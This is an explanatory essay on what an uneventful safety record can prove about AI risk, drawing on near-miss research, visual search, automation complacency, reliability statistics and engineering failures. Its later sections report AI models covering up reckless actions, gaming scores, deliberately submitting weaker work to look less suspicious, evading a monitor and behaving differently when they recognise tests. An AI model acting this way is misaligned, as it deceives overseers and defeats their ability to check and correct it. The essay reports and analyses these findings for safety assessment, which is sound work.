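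In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors were among the participants who rated a manager's decisions on a space project. The project ended in success, in failure or in a near miss, where only chance had averted failure. Both groups rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. Participants judged the manager by the outcome, even when it depended on luck.

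In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect later decisions. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it, knowing that conditions could damage its wheels. According to the paper's supplement, everyone received the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose to drive more often and judged driving to be less risky.

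It was reasonable for these participants to take an earlier escape into account, since it is some evidence that the rover is tougher than feared, but the adjustment should usually be small. Suppose engineers are unsure whether a drive in bad conditions has a 10 percent or a 2 percent chance of wrecking the rover, and think the two equally likely, so their overall estimate is 6 percent. Three safe drives should lower that estimate to about 5.5 percent. If they are already certain of the 10 percent figure, three safe drives should not change it.

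Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not fit well. People who knew of a near miss felt that the situation was safer, but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling and the estimate come from different mental processes, a quick one that works by association and a slower one that follows rules. If they are right, asking a safety team to estimate the risk may not reveal complacency, because the estimate may stay the same while the team takes more chances.

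How people interpret a near miss also affects their later decisions. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier (2015) pointed to a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin about hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves. A homeowner whose house survived a storm could reason either way, depending on whether they thought about the sound roof or the tree that fell a few feet away.

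Reassurance seems to be the more common response to a near miss. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, from an association of workplace health specialists, calls the research on this "unequivocal" and says that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before harm occurs. "Unequivocal" is too strong if a change of wording can reverse the effect. But a lab controls the wording of its own reports. When a model gets into an outside company's computers during a test and does no lasting damage, the lab can write that the incident was contained, or that only the model's choice of target kept it from being serious. Both may be true, but these experiments suggest that readers would take different precautions depending on which one they read.

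### Looking for things that are rarely there

So far the problem has been how people interpret what they see. A long quiet period can also make them see less.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people whether cluttered pictures contained a tool, a task a little like screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people had got used to finding nothing and gave up on a picture sooner than it would typically take to find a tool.

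Such a screener will also think tools are even rarer than they are, unless someone else checks the pictures they passed. If 10,000 pictures contain 100 tools and the screener misses 30 percent of them, they find only 70.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people had seen the tools but, after pressing "no" hundreds of times, pressed it again before they could stop themselves. When people could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, used harder pictures that looked more like X-rayed bags, and people still often missed some types of rare targets even when they could correct their answers. So hasty key presses can explain errors on an easy task, but not all of the errors on a difficult one.

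The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 showing none to a hospital's ordinary breast screening workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12 percent. They knew the second session was a study, and a study differs from a busy clinic in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

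In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues attributed the higher miss rate for rare targets mostly to searchers wanting more evidence before they report one. Searchers' ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same. This makes the effect harder to call complacency. When targets are very rare, most suspicious shapes are harmless, and a screener who flags them all will waste a lot of other people's time. Wanting more evidence is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm do about equal harm, but not if a miss could let a bomb onto an aircraft.

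People who review the behavior of AI models are often looking for something much rarer than the tools in Wolfe's experiments. Someone reading Mythos 5.1's outputs at random might go weeks without finding one of the workarounds that Anthropic's monitoring picked up. The miss rates from these experiments don't carry over directly, because reading a transcript differs from scanning a picture. A lab can reduce the problem by planting known cases or using software to pick out suspicious exchanges, so that reviewers see problem cases more often. But a reviewer who sees only what the software selects can't catch anything it misses.

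### Watching a machine that usually works

Pilots and plant operators have supervised automated systems for decades. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on them and describes two related problems. In automation complacency, people monitor an automated system too little and miss its failures. In automation bias, they rely too heavily on a computer's advice, so they overlook problems it does not flag and sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

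*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) shows how a steady record contributes to complacency. People in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were supposed to step in if the automation missed one. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the failures.

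Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks to do at the same time. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. They also found that training, instructions and working in a team do not reliably prevent automation bias. These findings are discouraging for an organization that relies mainly on telling skilled people to be careful.

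*Attention and Complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) objects that missing a failure does not prove complacency unless the person was checking less often than the system's reliability justified. Anyone watching several things has to look away from each some of the time, and will miss whatever happens then. Someone who glances once a minute at a gauge that fails once a year may be dividing their attention very well. Few experiments have calculated the best rate of checking, so it is unclear how much of what psychologists call automation complacency is unjustified.

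### How people supervise AI agents

Millions of people now use coding agents, which means they watch a machine that usually works. These AI systems write software and act on a computer by running commands, changing files or fetching web pages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks for the user's approval before it takes such actions, but the user can switch on automatic approval.

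Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

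The rise in automatic approval is consistent with people ceasing to check after a run of harmless requests. Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a person can supervise well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* interprets the data similarly, saying that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by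 only four percentage points, so both descriptions are fair.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Anthropic found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), then because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of these reasons is about stopping something dangerous. A user who quickly corrects an agent that misunderstands the job may still pay no attention to which files it reads.

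Anthropic reports separate averages for approvals and interruptions, which do not show that the same people do both. Some experienced users might turn on automatic approval and leave the model unattended, while others check everything and interrupt constantly. People who have used a product 750 times are also not a random sample of those who tried it. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes beginners toward approving each step.

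The same study also found that people were less involved where the work was harder to follow. In a sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks showed signs of human involvement, compared with only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That gave the staff a good reason to step in less. But the success rate measures usefulness, and an agent can finish a task after taking a risk that nobody noticed.

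Approval rates alone cannot show whether people are paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving." But if only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect supervisor who refuses only dangerous requests would accept 99.9 percent of them. Detecting fatigue requires knowing what share of the dangerous requests people refuse.

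In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. They asked about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, and 64 percent of the developers said they often approved at least one type without looking closely. The figure was nearly as high, at 61 percent, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. These developers checked the finished code, but an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace there.

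The survey counts against the more comforting reading of Anthropic's data, that experienced users were exchanging one kind of supervision for another. If they were, the developers who gave agents the most freedom should have had other safeguards in place. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom generally approved more of their work without close review, and did not make greater use of safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20 percent of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did. However, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is the behavior Anthropic describes.

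Most of the developers were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but the more concerned ones were no more likely to use safeguards. Those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who knew of none (70 percent against 43 percent). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. An incident that hurt somebody else may work like a near miss, leaving people aware of the danger but no more careful, but the survey can't establish that. It relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, and the researchers discarded almost two thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast.

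Fatigue and confidence can both lead people to approve an agent's requests without checking them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving "rather than growing trust". If so, some of the decline in checking has little to do with a clean record. A person who faces hundreds of requests a session might stop reading them on the first day, before the agent has a track record. Anthropic's finding that automatic approval rises gradually over hundreds of sessions fits better with growing trust, though people may also take that long to lose patience.

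*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge, for example by showing a short command that ran a script but not what the script did, so a more attentive user would not always have helped. As with avalanche accidents on familiar slopes, nobody counted the uneventful cases, so the reports do not show how much automatic approval raises the risk.

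Anthropic responded by handing many of the approvals to another AI model. In what it calls auto mode, a classifier checks actions that could do real damage and blocks any the user does not seem to have authorized. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17 percent. Anthropic considers this a large improvement for people who had turned off all the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every request carefully. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, in some cases because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

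## How much a run of uneventful deployments can prove

Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much confidence a clean record justifies in the simplest case, where every deployment carries the same unknown risk and the result of one doesn't affect the next. AI releases don't fit this case well, mainly because each new model differs from the last, so the calculation probably overstates the confidence warranted when a lab's models keep getting stronger.

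### Twelve clean releases and the rule of three

Suppose a lab has released twelve models and none has caused serious harm. If each release had a chance p of causing it, the chance of twelve clean releases would be (1 − p)^12. At p = 50 percent, a lab would get such a record only once in 4,096 tries, so the record is strong evidence that the risk is lower than that. At 10 percent, the chance is 28 percent, so a clean record would hardly be surprising.

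By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left after n clean trials is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For twelve releases, 0.05^(1/12) is about 0.78, so the bound is about 22 percent per release. The record is therefore compatible with a more than one in five chance that the next release causes serious harm.

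There is a shortcut for longer records. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the formula shrinks to p = 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
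| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule for more than 30 cases. They wanted surgeons to remember it whenever reading of an operation with no complications, or when they had not yet had a disaster of their own.

The bound means that if the true risk were above 22 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) interprets a similar bound on accidents this way. The bound is easily misread as a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 22 percent. It is also not a best guess, so a critic who announced a 22 percent chance of disaster at the next release would be misusing the figure as badly as a lab that announced zero. *Estimating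 Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of a prior

Calculating a probability for the next release requires a prior, meaning how likely each value of p seemed before the first release. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this uniform prior, the chance of n clean releases in a row, averaged over every possible p, is 1/(n + 1).

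Before the first release, the chance of reaching twelve clean releases was 1/13 and the chance of reaching thirteen was 1/14. Dividing the second by the first gives 13/14, the chance that a lab with twelve clean releases gets the next one right too. Its chance of failure is therefore 1 in 14, about 7 percent. The chance of reaching 24 was 1/25, so the chance that the next twelve are all clean is 1/25 divided by 1/13, which is 13/25, or 52 percent.

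But the uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the first release would end in disaster, and few people thought that about early chatbots. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1, and lowers the chance of failure next time from 1 in 14 to 1 in 26. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can conflict in this way. It recommends using what is known about the risk, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative."

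The record changes a confident person's estimate much less. Someone whose prior is equivalent to having already seen 98 clean releases would put the risk at 1 percent before the lab's first release and at 0.9 percent after twelve clean ones. They may well be right, but they had nearly all of their confidence before the first release. The record also barely distinguishes a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk, since a lab would get through twelve releases without incident 89 percent of the time if the risk were 1 percent and 99 percent of the time if it were 0.1 percent.

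### Counting models, conversations or attempts

The same lab might have a billion conversations on record, in which case the rule of three would put the risk below 3 in a billion per conversation. Both counts are legitimate, but this one concerns the chance that one more conversation with the existing models goes badly. The twelve releases are the relevant count for the chance that a new model turns out to be dangerous.

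Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten has a hidden flaw that causes serious harm in one conversation in a million. A lab releases twelve models, each has 100 million conversations with users, and nothing goes wrong. A flawed model would have caused about 100 incidents, so the lab can be practically certain that none of the twelve has the flaw. But the chance that the thirteenth has it is still 1 in 10. Another billion conversations with the first twelve would not change that, because they would only test the same twelve models again.

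Conversations may not be independent tests even of the model that produced them. Failures can cluster, as when a sudden change in road conditions leads a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that assuming independence can make safety claims too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a spotless record gives less confidence than one with a few failures, because the spotless record might be one long good spell, whereas a few scattered failures suggest that the results don't come in spells.

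The count should also exclude occasions when harm was impossible. If one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to build a weapon, a billion conversations contain about 1,000 attempts. A clean record then bounds the risk at 3 in 1,000 per attempt, which is a million times weaker than the bound of 3 in a billion per conversation.

Even models are hard to count, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could count as one release or two. A lab's successive models also come from much the same people and methods, so twelve releases may amount to fewer than twelve separate tests.

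### The limits of failure-free testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI labs did. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that complex software met a requirement such as the civil airliner standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

If an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance they should give it of running another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, that chance is one half, however long the clean record is. Laplace's rule gives a similar result for releases. After twelve clean releases, the chance that the next twelve will also be clean is 52 percent, and the chance of an equally long clean run gets closer to one half as the number of releases grows.

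Establishing even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Anyone who is confident in such a system after a feasible test must have been confident beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million only if they gave it a 46 percent chance before the test began.

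Littlewood and Strigini also considered a developer whose methods have worked every time so far, which is roughly the position of an AI lab with a clean record. After n successes, Laplace's rule gives the next product an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, or 13/14 after twelve successes. They thought even this was probably optimistic. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

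In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that how low a failure rate can be demonstrated depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They had not set a fixed limit, though some readers had concluded that no software could ever be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They added that cheap computers had since made very long simulated tests possible, which made it more important to ask whether the test equipment was trustworthy. A lab that runs millions of automated tests faces the same question about the program that grades the answers.

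A clean record still has some value as evidence. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) wrote that "safe, surprise-free operation under strict monitoring will rightly reassure us" about a type of system. In his example, there is a 90 percent chance that the risk of an accident is 1 in 10 million per mission, and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000 per mission, nearly all of it from the chance that the higher risk is the true one. A system with the higher risk would get through 300 missions without an accident only about 5 percent of the time. If 300 missions do pass without an accident, the probability of the higher risk therefore falls from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent, and the overall risk falls to about 1 in 18,000.

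A clean record is good evidence that a safety argument contains no large mistakes, since a large mistake would usually have shown up by now. A lab that fears its new model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations can nearly rule that out after a million clean ones, provided someone would have noticed the advice. The record also shows that the model and its safeguards together have coped with the use they actually got, which is a good reason to keep using the same model in the same way.

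### Expanding use in stages

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) presents a method for using a system's safety record to decide how quickly to expand its use. The main example is self-driving vehicles. Drivers in the United States have about one fatality per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do at least as well, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a fatality. The manufacturer can't drive that far before selling any cars, so Bishop and colleagues instead ask how much longer the cars can run before the chance of an accident becomes unacceptable.

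An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify one. The conservative version requires only the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. It fills in the rest of the prior with whichever possibility gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose 92 of 100 designs are faultless. A very severe fault in any of the other eight would already have caused a failure, and a very mild one would probably cause no trouble in the period ahead. The worst case is in between, where each fault had roughly a 70 percent chance of staying hidden so far. Five or six of the eight faulty designs would then still have clean records, for a total of 97 or 98 with the faultless ones. Over a future period five times as long as the past one, nearly five of those 97 or 98 would fail, which is about 5 percent.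 So someone who was 92 percent confident at the start that a design was faultless can now be 95 percent confident that it will run without failure for five times as long as it already has. Bishop and colleagues call this future period the confidence horizon.

| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Confidence horizon at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 95% | 100 times past operation |
| 92% | 5 times |
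| 82% | equal to past operation |
| 50% | one fifth |
| 7% | one twenty-fifth |

If the method applied to AI releases, a lab that started with even odds of having no dangerous fault could be confident about only two or so more releases after its first twelve uneventful ones. Growing use also shortens the time this confidence covers. If a manufacturer adds vehicles at a steady rate, a record that supports confidence in five times as much operation as in the past covers a period only about one and a half times as long as the record, because the larger fleet reaches that amount of operation sooner.

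The method assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, that accidents on different trips are independent and equally likely, and that past trips are a fair sample of future ones. A single accident wipes out the confidence. Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions may well hold for a driverless truck in a mine. They would hold for cars on public roads only during the short periods between upgrades, unless the manufacturer could convincingly show that each upgrade made the car no less safe. A frontier model that a lab replaces every few months is more like the car.

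Later work tries to reuse some of the old evidence after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving system that moves to a new environment with fewer hazards. In its numerical example, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old environment can replace only about 120 in the new one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A lab can learn more from a clean test than the number of passes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how close each test question came to causing a failure. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so even a question it nearly always refuses may have a small chance of getting a dangerous answer. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability. The rule of three gives the same bound for any two clean tests of 1,000 questions, but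 if the worst question had a 1 in 50 chance of a dangerous answer in one test and a 1 in a billion chance in the other, the second result is far more reassuring.

To forecast what will happen with more questions, the method converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. At high scores, the share S of questions that score above ψ tends to follow a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. The highest score among n questions should then be about −(log n + b)/a.

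Researchers tested this forecasting method on questions that another AI model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict how likely the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit a dangerous answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact dangerous answer, because that takes little compute to calculate. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though a model may not act the way it answers.

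Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as the test set contained, and those questions were always of the same kind. But real users find new uses for a model, and attackers try a different approach when one fails.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail even without such a change. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about 100. A line fitted to the test scores describes only the common kinds of prompt. They also tried the forecast on real users' prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one case that they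 chose to illustrate a large error.

They propose training the model so that the forecast fits it better. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. Such training could in principle make a model more predictable by making it worse, so they blocked changes that would raise a risk score.

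Other researchers try to produce rare failures more efficiently so they can extrapolate less. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that directs more computation to partly written answers that seem to be heading toward the behavior being studied. Ordinary sampling might need a million answers to estimate the frequency of something that happens once in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines efficient sampling with forecasting. It used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 questions to predict the worst risks among the other 70 percent. The predictions were good, but a public release involves a much larger increase in scale.

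Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI test a new model more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. The earlier conversations supply only the situations, so the old model's good behavior does not count as evidence that the new one will behave well. OpenAI has started using the method in its pre-release reviews. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92 percent of the time. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the typical estimate of a problem's frequency was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor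 of about 10.

Replaying old conversations with a new model gives much better information about common problems than a clean record could, but the rule of three still applies to very rare ones. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across several models. Even if a lab replayed all of them with a single model and found no failures, the true rate could still be two per million conversations. At the scale of today's chatbots, that could mean thousands of failures a day. The replayed conversations also include only what people asked of older models, and users may bring different work to a stronger one.

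## Why a weaker model's record may not carry over to a stronger one

The rule of three and Laplace's rule apply to a lab's next model only to the extent that evidence from its earlier models transfers, meaning that it also holds for the new one. Evidence transfers less well when the new model can do harm that the earlier ones could not, when people give it more access and harder work, when it can tell a test from real use, or when it has different safeguards.

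### Harm the earlier models could not do

Suppose the risk of releasing a model is its ability multiplied by its tendency. Ability is the chance that the model gets into a situation where it could cause serious harm. Tendency is the chance that it then does so, whether because of its own aims, through recklessness, or by helping someone who wants to do harm. Any figures given for either are invented.

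| | Tendency 0.5 | Tendency 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per release at ability 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Chance of twelve clean releases | 94% | 99% |
| Risk per release at ability 0.5 | 25% | 2.5% |

A lab would very probably get twelve clean releases with either tendency, so the record barely helps it tell which one its models have. If the lab first thought the two equally likely, it should now put the chance of the higher tendency at 49 percent. This uncertainty hardly matters while ability stays at 0.01, because the average risk is only about 0.3 percent per release. If ability rises to 0.5, the average risk rises to about 13 percent, even though the incident log is unchanged.

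More releases of weak models would not help much. With models of the old ability, the lab would need about 650 clean releases to bring the chance of the higher tendency down to 5 percent. With models of the new ability it would need only twelve, but it might run a 25 percent risk with each release. The calculation also assumes that tendency stays the same as ability grows, but the training that makes a model more capable can also change how it behaves, for better or worse.

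The Ariane 5 rocket blew up on its first flight, in June 1996, because of a fault that its predecessor, Ariane 4, could not have exposed. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to guidance software carried over from Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the guidance unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, which had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

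Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after liftoff, a number related to that speed grew too large for the software to convert, and the backup guidance unit shut down. The active unit, which ran the same software, shut down a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then treated that unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a nonexistent error, and the rocket broke up.

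Ariane 4 never gained horizontal speed fast enough in those seconds to trigger the fault, so another thousand clean flights would not have exposed it. The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. But the board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against flight paths, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's path out of the unit's specification.

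A ground test with the new flight path would have exposed the fault. The board accepted that there were valid technical reasons to leave the real guidance units out of the full simulations, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated them. The engineers knew how the new rocket would fly, but a lab often finds out what a new model can do only by testing it, so it may not know which of its old assumptions to recheck.

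### More access and harder work

People give a capable model jobs that they would not have given a weaker one. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model calls it the best-aligned model the company had released. It also concludes that the model posed a very low risk, but a higher one than any model before it.

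To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and can follow them to more dangerous, remote places. The guide's greater scope and skill "can more than cancel out an increase in caution." If the experienced guide makes half as many mistakes, but each is four times as likely to kill someone, clients face twice the risk of death.

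The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that the comparison makes the risk sound like one that adventurers choose. It argues that the public is more like the passengers on an airliner, with AI as the engine and to some extent the plane. That is a fair point about consent, but the comparison's reasoning about risk still holds, since an airline that bought more reliable engines and then flew through worse storms could also have more crashes.

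The guide comparison also shows how a good record can become less relevant when it leads people to use a model differently. Anthropic found Mythos Preview unusually reliable in early use, so its staff came to use it more broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than they had given earlier models. The extra trust may have been reasonable, but it was based on different work from what the model was now doing.

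Bridge builders have repeatedly taken a successful design further. In his 1977 doctoral thesis, Paul Sibly studied four types of large metal bridge that ended in dramatic collapses, cases that the engineer Henry Petroski retells in American Scientist (2004). Sibly and his adviser, A. C. Walker, later argued that the designers had made the bridges as strong as the accepted methods required, but that the new bridges behaved in ways those methods did not cover. Over the years, engineers had forgotten what the methods were based on and where they stopped being valid.

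The inspector who approved the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its design, which joined cast-iron beams end to end and braced them with wrought iron. According to a historian whom Petroski quotes, he approved it anyway because so many such bridges had apparently succeeded. The Dee Bridge was the longest of its type, at nearly 100 feet, and it collapsed the next year just after workers had added a load of gravel.

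The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in 1940, after a decade in which designers had made suspension bridges steadily narrower and more slender. It collapsed in a 42-mile-an-hour wind because of an aerodynamic effect that designers had not accounted for. Several other bridges had already started to move unexpectedly, and engineers had added cables to steady them without agreeing on where the cables should go.

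The other two collapses fit less well. The Tay Bridge had no unusually long spans, and its designer had badly underestimated the wind. The Quebec Bridge would have been the longest cantilever in the world, but an inquiry also blamed disorganized design and construction. Sibly's cases, like McCammon's accident records, leave out the successes. The collapses were about 30 years apart, though Sibly and Walker acknowledged that the interval might be a coincidence. Petroski speculated that another collapse was due around 2000. None came, although he counted the swaying of new footbridges in Paris and London as fulfilling the prediction.

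### When a model can recognize a test

If a model cannot tell a test from real use, its behavior in tests is a reasonable guide to its behavior after release. A lab that sees the two match for several models in a row may come to trust its tests. But a stronger model that notices when it is being tested could behave differently after release, and earlier models would have given the lab no warning of this.

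Anthropic treats a model's awareness of being tested as a key challenge in assessing its models. To measure how much this awareness mattered for Mythos Preview, researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that represent the idea of being tested and repeated a range of behavioral tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from the people deploying it and to help with misuse. Suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

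So Mythos Preview behaved somewhat better in those tests when it could recognize them, but the result doesn't suggest that its underlying behavior is much worse. Hua and colleagues (2025) showed that the method can work on a model they trained to behave differently in tests. Anthropic says this work somewhat supports the method in general, but that nobody has shown it would reliably catch such a problem in Anthropic's own tests. The company also did not use the method in its most realistic tests, where the model works with real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code.

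Anthropic relies mainly on records of its staff's real work with the model, where there is no test for the model to spot. It found the most worrying behavior of early versions in these records, after formal tests had failed to find it. The model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases seemed to cover them up. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behavior in training, when the model found ways to score well without doing the task properly, but did not know how this would carry over to real work. The company admitted that when it first let staff use the model, it had not known how much risk the model posed. Anthropic still needs artificial tests for extreme situations, because few of them come up in ordinary office work.

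A model might also hide what it can do. In one test of AI research skills, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had several answers that scored unfairly well and deliberately submitted a weaker one to look less suspicious. In another test, a model has to carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never managed this while writing out long reasoning, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time. That is still rare, but it makes a clean record slightly weaker evidence of safety.

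### From harmless situations to dangerous ones

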